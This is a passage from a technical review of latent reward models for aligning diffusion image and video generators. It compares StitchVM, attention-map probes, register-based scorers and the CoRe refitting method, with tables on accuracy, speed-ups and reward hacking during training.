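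The loss that StitchVM uses in practice differs from the one in the proof. CLIP and HPSv2 score an image by taking the dot product of an image vector and a text vector, both of length 1. StitchVM trains the student to reproduce the teacher's image vector and the features behind it, so training doesn't require the text encoder. But the average of several different unit vectors is shorter than 1, and the student rescales its vector to length 1. Suppose a latent could lead to two equally likely final images with perpendicular vectors, and the prompt's vector matches one of them exactly. The true average score is 0.5, but the student's best possible output, the average vector rescaled to length 1, gives 0.71. In principle, the student therefore overrates latents whose possible final images differ a lot.

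With HPSv3 as the teacher, the student learns to reproduce the visual features that HPSv3's language model takes as input. Because the student is again trained with squared error, it learns to predict the average of those features. The language model then scores this average, so the Jensen gap returns, in feature space instead of pixel space.

### Accuracy at each noise level

The table shows how the stitched models built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium perform as the noise increases. The first six rows give pairwise accuracy in per cent, with DiNa-LRM for comparison. The last row gives the percentage of COCO images for which CLIP ranks a correct caption first.

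| Scorer | Test pairs | Clean image | t = 0.1 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, stitched | HPDv2 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 75.7 |
| HPSv2, stitched | HPDv2 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 78.9 | 74.7 |
| DiNa-LRM | HPDv2 | – | 81.4 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
| HPSv3, stitched | ImageReward | 67.8 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 64.2 | 59.7 |
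| HPSv2, stitched | ImageReward | 67.1 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| DiNa-LRM | ImageReward | – | 60.6 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 54.1 |
| CLIP, stitched | Captions | 57.9 | 56.8 | 56.2 | 52.5 | 32.5 | 3.7 |

Up to t = 0.5, the stitched HPSv3 loses about a point of accuracy or less, so averaging the features does little harm in that range. Noise also hurts preference prediction far less than caption matching. At t = 0.75, HPSv2's accuracy on HPDv2 has dropped by about four points, while the number of captions CLIP gets right has fallen by over two fifths. Choosing one caption out of many requires detail that the noise has hidden, whereas the better of two images is often the one with the better layout.

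On HPDv2, the stitched HPSv2 is only slightly ahead of DiNa-LRM until the noise becomes extreme. That test favours the stitched model, because HPSv2 was trained on HPDv2's labels and StitchVM uses HPDv2's images. Its lead on the ImageReward pairs is larger and more convincing. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* stresses that StitchVM uses only unlabelled images, but the teacher was already trained on human labels.

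A control experiment removes the diffusion layers and feeds the noisy latent straight into the reward model's layers through a stitching layer, with 15 training passes instead of five. At t = 0.9, this version of HPSv2 gets 62.8% of the HPDv2 pairs right, compared with 74.7% with the diffusion layers. At t = 0.75, the CLIP version finds a correct caption for 2.8% of images, compared with 32.5% with the diffusion layers. Pretraining on noisy latents therefore accounts for much of the accuracy at high noise, as it did for LRM.

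StitchVM also works with UnifiedReward, a family of vision-language models that can judge which of two written answers about an image is better. The version with 9 billion parameters gets 84.4% of judgments right on clean images and 79.3% at t = 0.9, when the image is mostly noise. Accuracy probably drops so little because the wording of many answers makes it clear which one is better, in which case the test is a poor measure of how well the model judges noisy latents.

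### Steering and training with a stitched model

In diffusion posterior sampling with StitchVM, gradients pass only through the stitched model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with an aesthetic reward, this cut the time per image from 54.2 to 14.7 seconds, the paper's headline 3.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up was 3.2-fold with HPSv2 and about 2.3-fold on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Peak memory fell by about half.

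Quality also improved. Steering the Medium model towards HPSv2 raised that score from 0.283 to 0.335 with decoded estimates and to 0.348 with StitchVM. ImageReward, which neither method optimised, rose from 0.95 to 0.96 with decoded estimates and to 1.22 with StitchVM. The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each method, so the difference doesn't come from a setting that suited only one of them.

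In Feynman-Kac steering, StitchVM adds a selection step to the usual resampling. During roughly the first 40% of denoising, each particle draws two candidates for its next latent, and the stitched model picks the better one. This costs little, because the diffusion layers that score a latent would have to run at the next denoising step anyway. With HPSv2 as the target and four particles, the results were:

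| Method | SD 3.5 Medium: HPSv2 | GenEval | FLUX.1-dev: HPSv2 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 0.282 | 62% | 0.301 | 62% |
| Best of four finished images | 0.284 | 63% | 0.314 | 65% |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 0.283 | 62% | 0.314 | 66% |
| With StitchVM | 0.303 | 69% | 0.318 | 68% |

The gain on the Medium model looks large partly because the baselines are weak. Choosing the best of four images by HPSv2 raised HPSv2 by only 0.002, and it should raise it by more. On FLUX.1-dev, where best-of-four works as expected, StitchVM adds only a little. Even there, StitchVM with eight particles and six candidates each matched ordinary steering with 14 particles while using a third less compute.

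A stitched model can also steer a larger generator that has the same autoencoder. Steering Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large towards HPSv2 with a scorer built on the Medium model gave a score of 0.309, compared with 0.310 for a scorer built on the Large model.

The stitched model allows generation to stop early during training. DRaFT, a reward-gradient method, normally generates a whole image and passes the reward's gradient back through only the last few denoising steps, because longer chains take a lot of memory and can become unstable. With StitchVM, DRaFT stops between the third and seventh of ten steps and uses the gradient of the predicted reward at that point, so earlier steps get a direct signal.

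DiffusionNFT generates images, scores them, adds noise to them, and then uses ordinary diffusion training to pull the model towards high-scoring images and away from low-scoring ones. With StitchVM, it stops generating between steps 12 and 17 of 25, scores the unfinished latent, and adds further noise to it.

The table compares training runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward was the sum of HPSv2 and a CLIP score, and the original image models scored the finished images.

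| Training | GPU-hours | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT, last step | 128 | 0.308 | 0.89 | 53% |
| DRaFT, last three steps | 128 | 0.329 | 1.36 | 66% |
| DRaFT, one step, with StitchVM | 95 | 0.348 | 1.47 | 69% |
| DRaFT, three steps, with StitchVM | 100 | 0.347 | 1.47 | 71% |
| DiffusionNFT | 192 | 0.347 | 1.50 | 67% |
| DiffusionNFT with StitchVM | 85 | 0.347 | 1.50 | 68% |
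| Flow-GRPO-Fast | 122 | 0.348 | 1.44 | 65% |

DRaFT improves in both speed and quality, which fits the idea that it lacked a signal for the early steps. DiffusionNFT becomes 2.3 times faster but ends up at about the same quality. It already trained at every noise level, so it benefits mainly from not having to finish its images. These hours exclude building the stitched models, which took about ten hours for HPSv2.

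DiffusionNFT did consistently worse on all five measures when it stopped very early, between steps 2 and 12, than when it stopped between steps 12 and 17. PRFL also gained least from the noisiest steps, unlike LPO. DiffusionNFT compares latents from separate runs, so errors in the predicted reward are less likely to cancel than they are among LPO's closely related candidates.

### Predicting the score from attention maps

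A student can learn from much less than the whole latent. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) use only the diffusion model's attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture. They noticed that early in denoising, the map for an object that later goes missing or comes out distorted is often scattered, while the map for a well-drawn object is compact.

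Their probe is a small convolutional network trained with squared-error regression to predict the finished image's ImageReward score from these maps and the timestep. Its training images come from the generator's own outputs for 15,000 prompts. Like a critic, it therefore predicts an average over the policy's own final images, though its only inputs are the attention maps and the timestep. The table shows the correlation between predicted and final scores on 5,000 new prompts, using 25 denoising steps.

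| Generator | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of about 0.5 after a single step is suspiciously high, because the latent is still almost pure noise. Much of the correlation probably comes from the prompts, because a probe that recognises hard prompts can predict low scores without learning anything about the particular sample.

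The seed-selection test supports this suspicion. Cui and colleagues start ten images for each prompt, stop at step 5, and finish only the one with the highest predicted score. On FLUX.1-dev, this raised ImageReward from 1.02 to 1.06. If scores for a single prompt were normally distributed and had a correlation of 0.75 with the probe's predictions, choosing the best of ten should raise the score by about 1.15 standard deviations. The standard deviation would then be only 0.035, which is implausibly small on a scale from roughly −2 to 2. So the probe must be much worse at comparing images for the same prompt than at comparing prompts. The probe did better on SDXL, where ImageReward rose from 0.71 to 0.82.

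Seed selection takes 70 denoising steps per prompt, enough to finish nearly three images, but the paper doesn't compare it with finishing that many and keeping the best. The paper also uses the probe to sort unfinished samples during Flow-GRPO training, which made the PickScore rise faster and more smoothly.

### Registers that read a frozen transformer

Feng and colleagues' method, Latent Reward Registers, adds 32 learned tokens, called registers, to a frozen diffusion transformer. The transformer represents the noisy latent and the prompt as tokens, which exchange information through attention. The registers gather information from these image and text tokens through the first 12 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The image and text tokens receive no information from the registers, so the generator's output does not change.

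The registers mostly reuse the frozen model's attention weights. Training adds a new query projection, which determines what the registers attend to, and a small network that combines their final state with features from blocks 4, 8 and 12. Separate output heads then predict the rankings of HPSv3 and ImageReward. The trained parts have 148 million parameters. Without the registers, average accuracy on noisy pairs drops from 68.3% to 64.3%, so they capture information that simple pooling of the frozen features misses.

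The training set has about 30,000 prompts with four images each. The teachers rank the clean images, and the heads learn to reproduce that order from noisy versions. Training uses the same noise draw for both images in a pair, along with DiNa-LRM's noise-dependent variance. The labels record only which image scored higher, so a pair with teacher scores of 8.1 and 8.0 gets the same label as one with scores of 12 and 5, and the regression proof does not apply.

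### One gradient for training and sampling

Feng and colleagues use the registers' gradient with respect to z_t to change individual denoising steps. Let μ be the next latent that the frozen generator would produce, and let Δ be its step from z_t to μ. The root mean square, RMS, measures the typical size of the numbers in an array. If ĝ is the reward gradient rescaled to an RMS of 1, the improved next latent is

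μ + α · RMS(Δ) · ĝ.

If the generator's step has an RMS of 0.1 and α is 0.3, the correction has an RMS of 0.03. Scaling the correction to the size of the step keeps an unusually large gradient from moving the latent too far.

During sampling, the method continues from the improved latent. The strength α is 0.3 above t = 0.8, much smaller at middle noise levels, and zero below t = 0.2, where corrections could distort fine detail. During training, the model generates images itself, and the formula gives a target for the next step at each latent it visits. Training then reduces the squared distance between the model's next latent and that target, without passing gradients through a chain of steps.

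The next table compares training methods that all used HPSv3 as the reward. AlignProp is another reward-gradient method. MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA rate an image's visual quality without using the prompt, and none of the methods used them for training.

| Training | SD3 Medium: HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA | FLUX.1-dev: HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | 73.2 | 0.694 | 9.89 | 72.9 | 0.669 |
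| ReFL | 10.84 | 67.0 | 0.512 | 12.00 | 56.8 | 0.428 |
| AlignProp | 11.20 | 68.1 | 0.580 | 11.83 | 59.4 | 0.481 |
| Flow-GRPO | 10.26 | 74.3 | 0.692 | 12.06 | 75.9 | 0.697 |
| DiffusionNFT | 9.51 | 72.4 | 0.551 | 11.54 | 75.1 | 0.695 |
| Registers | 11.57 | 74.9 | 0.726 | 12.38 | 74.4 | 0.648 |

ReFL and AlignProp, which follow the gradient of the pixel reward model, raise HPSv3 but lower both quality measures, especially on FLUX.1-dev. This looks like reward hacking. The registers reach the highest HPSv3 scores with little or no loss of quality. Feng and colleagues report that the registers match Flow-GRPO's HPSv3 score with 14 to 33 times fewer GPU-hours.

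With ImageReward as the reward, the results are mixed. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, ReFL beat the registers on ImageReward (1.678 to 1.444), MUSIQ (75.0 to 72.1) and CLIP-IQA (0.716 to 0.674), so pixel gradients evidently don't always ruin the images. On FLUX.1-dev, ReFL fell behind again, and its CLIP-IQA dropped to 0.425. The registers' training also keeps every target close to a step of the original generator, so some of the quality they preserve may come from that limit and not from scoring latents.

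Steering without training gives part of the benefit of training. It raised HPSv3 from 8.55 to 10.70 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, about 70% of the gain from training, and from 9.89 to 11.03 on FLUX.1-dev, a little under half of that gain. Demon, a method that searches over the noise with an image reward model, reached only 9.09 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 9.56 on FLUX.1-dev. But when the target was ImageReward, Demon did better than the registers on both generators.

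As a control, Feng and colleagues kept the size of each correction but changed its direction to that of classifier-free guidance. HPSv3 didn't improve (8.50), so the reward gain comes from the registers' direction. But CLIP-IQA rose from 0.694 to 0.720, most of the way to the registers' 0.728, so the improvement in visual quality may have little to do with the reward.

Steering with registers increases the time per image from 3.0 to 5.4 seconds, but memory rises only from 16.9 to 17.6 GB because the registers share the generator's backbone. Applying the correction only above t = 0.8 cuts the time to 4.0 seconds and keeps about 80% of the HPSv3 gain. Most of the benefit of steering comes from the noisiest steps, as it does with LPO.

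### How much a very noisy latent reveals

Feng and colleagues also compared several latent scorers at t = 0.8 on 54,170 human-labelled pairs from four test sets, where chance accuracy is 50%. They ran the comparison themselves and rebuilt PRFL's reward model for images, so the rival methods may not have performed as well as they could.

| Scorer | Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRM (SD 1.5) | Latent at t = 0.8 | 56.4% |
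| LRM (SDXL) | Latent at t = 0.8 | 58.0% |
| PRFL's reward model | Latent at t = 0.8 | 63.9% |
| Diffusion Probe | Latent at t = 0.8 | 65.0% |
| DiNa-LRM | Latent at t = 0.8 | 66.5% |
| Registers, both heads | Latent at t = 0.8 | 68.3% |
| ImageReward | Clean image | 65.3% |
| PickScore | Clean image | 69.5% |
| HPSv3 | Clean image | 74.8% |

HPSv3 scores 24.8 points above chance on clean images. The registers still score 18.3 points above chance when the latent is 80% noise. A version built on FLUX.1-dev averages 70.0%, slightly more than PickScore achieves on clean images.

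Averaging over an area reduces noise but preserves coarse structure. If the clean latent's values have a typical size of 1, each value in z_t contains a signal of about 0.2 and noise of about 0.8. Averaging over an 8-by-8 patch reduces the noise to 0.1, while any signal that is constant across the patch stays at 0.2. Layout and large areas of colour are therefore still recoverable, but fine texture is not.

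The ranking of the latent scorers partly reflects their training data, and LRM is again barely above chance on the HPDv3 pairs. The registers' lead over DiNa-LRM comes from three of the test sets; on HPDv2, DiNa-LRM is ahead by 78.8% to 78.1%. The StitchVM paper reports 78.2% for DiNa-LRM on HPDv2 at t = 0.75, so Feng and colleagues don't seem to have disadvantaged it. Their comparison omits StitchVM, but the HPSv3 version of StitchVM scored 80.9% on HPDv2 at t = 0.75 and 75.7% at t = 0.9, so it would probably come close to the registers at t = 0.8.

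### Surrogates for video rewards

StitchVM needs a teacher made of network layers that it can cut and join, so it can't directly use an object detector with a counting rule or any other program that only returns a number. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* names this as a limitation and suggests first training a surrogate network for such rewards.

In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) uses a surrogate reward model for video. The method, DOLLAR, compresses a video diffusion model into a generator that needs only four denoising steps and runs 15.6 times faster than the original. Imitating the original limits how good the generator can become, so DOLLAR also trains it on a reward. To save memory, DOLLAR trains a compact network to predict the pixel-based reward model's score from the video latent, then uses that network's gradient to train the generator.

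Training the surrogate requires only the teacher's scores, so the teacher can rate single frames, whole videos or their match to the prompt, and it doesn't have to be differentiable. But the surrogate lacks StitchVM's main advantage, because a compact network trained on scores alone inherits none of the teacher's internal features. Ding also applies the surrogate to the output of a few-step generator, so it mainly removes the mismatch between latents and pixels. The gap between a half-finished sample and its expected reward matters less with only four steps.

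### What the student inherits

A student model also learns its teacher's errors, so if HPSv2 overrates glossy pictures, a student that reproduces its scores perfectly will steer the generator towards gloss from the first steps. The images in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* show signs of this. The paper reports that the StitchVM-trained generators produce images with sharper details and more saturated colours, which it calls characteristic of tuning on HPSv2. The gain in GenEval is therefore better evidence than the HPSv2 scores that the generators improved.

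The registers' HPSv3 head is more accurate than their ImageReward head, and the same is true of the teachers. On HPDv3 pairs at t = 0.8, the HPSv3 head is right 70.0% of the time and the ImageReward head 63.2%. On clean images, the teachers are right 76.0% and 58.7% of the time, respectively.

The ImageReward head therefore agrees with people more often on very noisy latents than its teacher does on the clean images. Its average across all four test sets is also higher, at 66.2% compared with 65.3%. This may be because noise hides details that ImageReward misjudges. The two heads also share registers, so the ImageReward head may have benefited from features the registers learned from HPSv3's rankings. Training each head with its own registers would show which explanation is right.

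## Where scoring noisy latents fails

A latent reward model takes the same kind of array that the generator works on, but it may never have trained on arrays like the ones it has to score. LRM, DRM and PRFL's reward model all trained on latents of finished images or videos with noise added by the forward process. During alignment, they instead score visited latents, those the generator itself reaches. The generator also keeps changing, while the reward model usually stays fixed.

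### When forward-noised and visited latents match

A sampler that starts from pure noise and follows exact velocity predictions produces latents with the same distribution, at every noise level, as noised images from the model's training distribution. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* notes that, if the policy is exact, training a value model on forward-noised latents has the same best solution as training it on the policy's own latents. This equivalence also requires the scorer's training images to come from the distribution that the generator learned. LRM doesn't meet this condition because its training images come from a mixture of generators.

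Real generators depart from this ideal even before alignment. A denoising network trains on noised versions of real images, but during sampling its input is its own slightly wrong output from the previous step. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced it to the prediction error at each sampling step, and reduced it without retraining by scaling down the network's output. *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the error accumulates, with a wrong latent causing a worse prediction, which puts the next latent further off. Before alignment, the effect on latent scorers is probably modest, since generators with exposure bias still produce good images.

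Alignment deliberately changes which latents the model produces. If one latent's soft value is 3 points higher than another's, p*, the optimal model under a KL penalty, increases its frequency relative to the other by a factor of about 20. When a scorer's estimate replaces the true value, latents the scorer overrates become more common in the same way. If those latents were rare in its training data, the scorer had few examples from which to learn that they are bad.

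Noise hides some of this shift. Suppose alignment moves the mean of one number in the finished latent from 0 to 2, with a standard deviation of 1. At t = 0.8, the mean of the noisy number moves by only 0.4, about half its standard deviation. But if 100 independent numbers move like this, a classifier could tell old noisy latents from new ones about 99% of the time, and a video latent contains far more than 100 numbers.

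An exact sampler for p* would still visit latents that look like noised versions of its own images, so retraining the scorer on fresh images from the generator, with noise added, would close the gap. Actual reward training does not guarantee that the latents will look this way. A PRFL update adjusts one denoising step to raise the score of the next latent, but nothing in the update makes that latent resemble a noisy version of a good video. Mi and colleagues alternate these updates with ordinary diffusion training on real videos, which pulls the generator back toward such latents.

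### Training against a fixed latent reward

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) studied training without that pull and then with it, using Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open video generator. Their reward model pools features from the generator's eighth transformer block and turns them into a score between 0 and 1. They trained the reward model on pairs of better and worse videos, froze it, and then trained the generator on its scores, much as PRFL does.

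Without real videos to anchor the generator, the reward rose to about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The decoded videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. Su and colleagues call this latent reward hacking.

The decline was slower with the anchor. Dynamic degree is again the share of videos with substantial motion. The last two columns give the mean scores of 256 real and 256 generated latents at timestep 591 of 1,000.

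| Step | Training reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Score, real | Score, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

The number of test videos with substantial motion fell from 49 to 20, out of 72. Subject consistency rose because an object that never moves looks the same in every frame.

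Su and colleagues attribute the failure to distributional escape, in which the generator leaves the region where the reward model had training data. Generated latents already outscored real ones before training, so their higher score alone is weak evidence of this, but the gap doubled from 0.12 to 0.24. The generated latents also moved closer together, with the typical distance between neighbours in the reward model's feature space falling from 1.16 to 0.74 times that of real latents. The generator was evidently converging on a narrow set of outputs that the reward model scored highly.

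The results for the anchored run are not fully consistent. A second table in the paper reports imaging quality of 60.0 at step 500 and shows almost no change in dynamic degree, whereas the table above shows the opposite pattern. A training curve in the appendix shows no clear upward trend in reward over 2,500 anchored updates. The evidence that training collapses without an anchor is much clearer than the evidence on how fast, or in what way, the anchored run declines.

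Su and colleagues also built reward models from four different depths of the generator and counted the updates before dynamic degree fell below 30%.

| Transformer block | Updates before motion collapsed | Correlation with imaging quality | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 0.54 | 76.4% |
| 12 | 510 | 0.43 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 420 | 0.41 | 68.2% |
| 16 | 290 | 0.37 | 71.6% |

The model built on block 16 was more accurate on human-preference pairs than the one built on block 4, but it failed sooner. Ranking the four models by how long they lasted gives the same order as the correlation column, which was measured on generated videos. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is a reason to check a latent scorer on the generator's own output as well as on labelled pairs.

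### Why latents might be easier to exploit

Su and colleagues give three reasons why a latent reward might fail faster than other rewards: latents are continuous, no decoder stands between the generator and the scorer, and the gradient path is short. They don't test any of these separately.

Because latents are continuous, a small change to one channel can change the reward. Su and colleagues contrast this with language models, which can only swap whole tokens. But pixel values are continuous too, so continuity can't explain a difference between latent and pixel rewards.

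The missing decoder is a more promising explanation. A generator might find changes to the latent that raise the score but leave the decoded image looking the same or worse. One way to test this is to decode each finished latent, re-encode the image and give the new latent to the same scorer. If hacking slowed, the decoder would be offering some protection.

The gradient path is short because the reward's gradient passes through only one denoising step before it changes the generator. In this design, the reward model also computes its score from the generator's own layers, so updating the generator can change the reward model too. Scoring latents doesn't require this sharing, since LRM and DiNa-LRM each use a separate network. The sharing may partly explain the speed of the collapse.

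Hacking can occur without a gradient from the reward. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DiNa-LRM's scores with Flow-GRPO-Fast, a version of Flow-GRPO that needs less compute and uses the scores but not their gradient. The images still showed clear signs of hacking by step 780. That is much later than step 15, which is consistent with a short gradient path speeding up the failure, but the generators and training methods differ too much for a firm conclusion.

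### Refitting the reward model as the generator changes

The remedy that Su and colleagues propose, CoRe, keeps training the reward model on the generator's latest output. Each round uses a prompt with two real videos, one good and one bad:

1. Run the generator to a random timestep between 200 and 800, and add noise to both real videos up to the same level.
2. Train the small scoring network on top of the generator's features, with the generator frozen. Repeat this ten times with new samples.
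3. Freeze the scoring network and update the generator once.

With r for the score before it is squeezed between 0 and 1, the loss for the scoring network is

−log σ(r_good − r_generated) − 0.5 log σ(r_good − r_bad).

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses. With the first term alone, the network could succeed by telling real videos from generated ones, and the generator would then learn to make videos that look real instead of good. The bad real videos, such as static or unstable ones, make the network rank by quality as well.

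The generator's loss has three parts. The first is max(0, r_good − r_generated), which is zero once the generated latent scores as high as the good real one. The second pulls the generated latent's features towards those of the good video for the same prompt. The third is the ordinary diffusion training loss on real videos.

The limit on the reward matters as much as the refitting. In an earlier version, the generator's target was a fixed score of 0.9. The refitted network scored both real and generated latents at about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and every update kept pushing it towards a higher score. With the relative target, the reward term was zero in 44% of updates. The table compares the versions, and its average covers six measures of video quality.

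| Training | Step | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 81.4 |
| Refitting, fixed target | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 95.6 | 83.6 |
| Refitting, fixed target | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 97.5 | 73.4 |
| Refitting, relative target | 500 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 | 80.8 |
| Relative target and feature pull | 600 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 91.2 | 81.4 |
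| CoRe, main result | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 92.9 | 84.1 |

Refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples did not prevent the collapse on its own. Motion first increased and then almost vanished. Stopping that run at step 300 would have given nearly the same average as CoRe.

The main result also needs some caution, because neither of the two runs in the appendix with the relative target and the feature pull matches it. They average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the untrained generator. It is unclear what produced the higher figure, but the gain comes mostly from more motion.

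CoRe lowered imaging quality by 3.5 points, subject consistency by 3.5 and smoothness by 1. Su and colleagues attribute the loss of consistency to the added motion. Static videos were as consistent as before, but consistency among moving ones fell from 0.95 to 0.90, apparently because the generator copied larger movements from the real videos. Imaging quality fell even for static videos, from 70.4 to 66.2, so the added motion can't explain all of that drop. Su and colleagues suspect the generator was picking up the look of its 480p training videos.

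On the full VBench benchmark, CoRe raised the total score from 83.96 to 84.92, compared with 84.78 for the best competing method. The largest gain was in controllability on the newer VBench-2.0, from 33.8 to 38.3. Training took about eight GPU-hours. Scoring at two timesteps per update instead of one raised the VBench total to 85.17 but took 2.3 times as long.

### Faults that a latent scorer may miss

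Liu and colleagues warn that a latent reward model may give too little weight to pixel-level flaws, which long training can then amplify. One reason is that the scorer works without a decoder, so it has no direct information about how a small change in the latent will look. Another is that DiNa-LRM adds noise up to t = 0.4 before it scores a finished image, and this noise can hide a faint grid or a slightly ragged edge, so the scorer does not penalise it.

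The grid artifacts in CoRe's unanchored run fit this explanation, because they appeared while the reward was close to its maximum. But the reward model was far outside its training data by then, so the run doesn't show that the model would miss the same artifacts in an ordinary video.

Liu and colleagues illustrate a different kind of failure. Late in training with Flow-GRPO-Fast, the generator added people to scenes when the prompt didn't mention any, and drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph. PickScore, which they tracked but didn't train on, rose with the reward at first, then levelled off or fell.

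An extra person is easy to detect in a latent, so these failures probably reflect DiNa-LRM's preferences. Liu and colleagues report that the model gives higher scores to images with people and tends to score an attractive picture with small errors above a plainer one that follows the prompt. A pixel reward model trained on the same comparisons might well do the same.

They found that a KL penalty, tighter clipping of updates and, in ReFL, continued training on ordinary images all delayed the hacking. They also suggest combining DiNa-LRM with a separate measure of prompt match and a light check on decoded pixels. The pixel check would address artifacts invisible in the latent, but it would do little about a bias toward anime.

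### When the final reward is wrong

A latent critic predicts the final reward, so a better critic only makes training the policy on that reward more efficient. If the reward doesn't measure something people care about, the critic won't measure it either.

Liang and colleagues saw reward hacking very early in training when they used GenEval as the only reward. The requested objects were correct, but the backgrounds became simple or disappeared, and the same structures recurred from image to image. Preference rewards led to milder hacking, in which the images settled into a few styles, colours and layouts.

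*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in Janus-Pro, which generates images as sequences of tokens rather than by diffusion. Training it with an object detector's output as the reward gave simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. The problem therefore doesn't require a latent critic or a diffusion model.

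A KL penalty slowed the growth of the GenEval reward, but Liang and colleagues found that runs with and without it looked much the same once they had reached similar rewards. Under p*, images with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities, so the best penalised model shouldn't remove backgrounds just because GenEval doesn't score them. Backgrounds probably disappear anyway because plain ones make objects easier to detect, which raises the average score. *GARDO* (2025) points out that the penalty slows learning because it holds the policy close to the original model, which is usually far from optimal.

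Adding a second reward addresses the cause more directly. When Liang and colleagues trained with GenEval and HPSv2.1 together, the generator kept the objects and drew richer scenes around them. Their critic uses a shared backbone with a separate output head for each reward, because the rewards have different scales. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing a single shared head with separate heads raised GenEval from 42.4% to 49.9% and HPSv2.1 from 0.314 to 0.344.

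The next table shows the results of training on three rewards with equal weights.

| Generator | Training | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | 0.225 | 0.173 | 15.6% |
| SD 1.5 | DDPO | 0.259 | 0.300 | 38.3% |
| SD 1.5 | Group-relative | 0.281 | 0.347 | 46.9% |
| SD 1.5 | PPO, latent critic | 0.290 | 0.344 | 49.9% |
| SD 3.5 M | None | 0.228 | 0.175 | 20.1% |
| SD 3.5 M | Group-relative | 0.280 | 0.339 | 77.1% |
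| SD 3.5 M | PPO, latent critic | 0.277 | 0.313 | 92.4% |

(DDPO diverged on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.)

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the critic led group-relative training by 15 points on GenEval but fell behind it on HPSv2.1. Liang and colleagues add up the three scores, which gives the critic 1.51 and group-relative training 1.39, but GenEval dominates the sum because it has by far the widest range. Comparing each gain with the gain from training on that reward alone is more informative. The critic kept 93% of its GenEval gain and 73% of its HPSv2.1 gain, while group-relative training kept 75% and 89%.

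The two methods therefore balanced the rewards differently, and the table can't show which balance is better. HPSv2.1 was included to keep the images looking good, so the critic's lead on GenEval may have come with worse-looking images. Training each method with several reward weightings would show whether the critic can match the group-relative method's HPSv2.1 score and still lead on GenEval.

Adding more rewards only postpones the problem. Liang and colleagues report that shortcuts can still dominate if training goes on long enough, and they recommend stopping early.

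### Pixel rewards are hacked too

A defender of latent scorers can reply that reward models that score decoded images also fail. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro in separate runs with HPSv2, an object detector, a vision-language model that checks images against the prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the detector. All four runs produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. In the run with HPSv2 alone, the quality measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

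They also tested pixel reward models on 202 pairs in which one image had artifacts and the other had none, and the results show that access to pixels is not enough to detect such flaws. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is within sampling error of chance. ImageReward did best among the existing models, with 68%, while a widely used aesthetic predictor reached only 42%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

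Hong and colleagues did better with a scorer built to find artifacts. They gave a vision-language model an instruction that was automatically refined using about 200 example images, and the model chose the clean image in 80% of pairs. Adding this scorer to HPSv2 during training raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

Diffusion models show the same weakness. In an example from *GARDO*, Flow-GRPO raised text accuracy but lowered image quality. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) addresses this much as CoRe does, by training the reward against the generator's current images. It reports benchmark scores comparable to Flow-GRPO's and a 70% win rate on image quality with PickScore as the reward, though training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality.

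Existing comparisons don't settle whether latent rewards are worse than pixel rewards. Liu and colleagues trained the same generator with DiNa-LRM and with HPSv3, but stopped after 150 updates, before reward hacking was visible. Mi and colleagues' pixel baseline scored only the first frame of each video. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with HPSv3, pixel gradients damaged image quality more than the latent registers did, the opposite of what we would expect from CoRe's argument.

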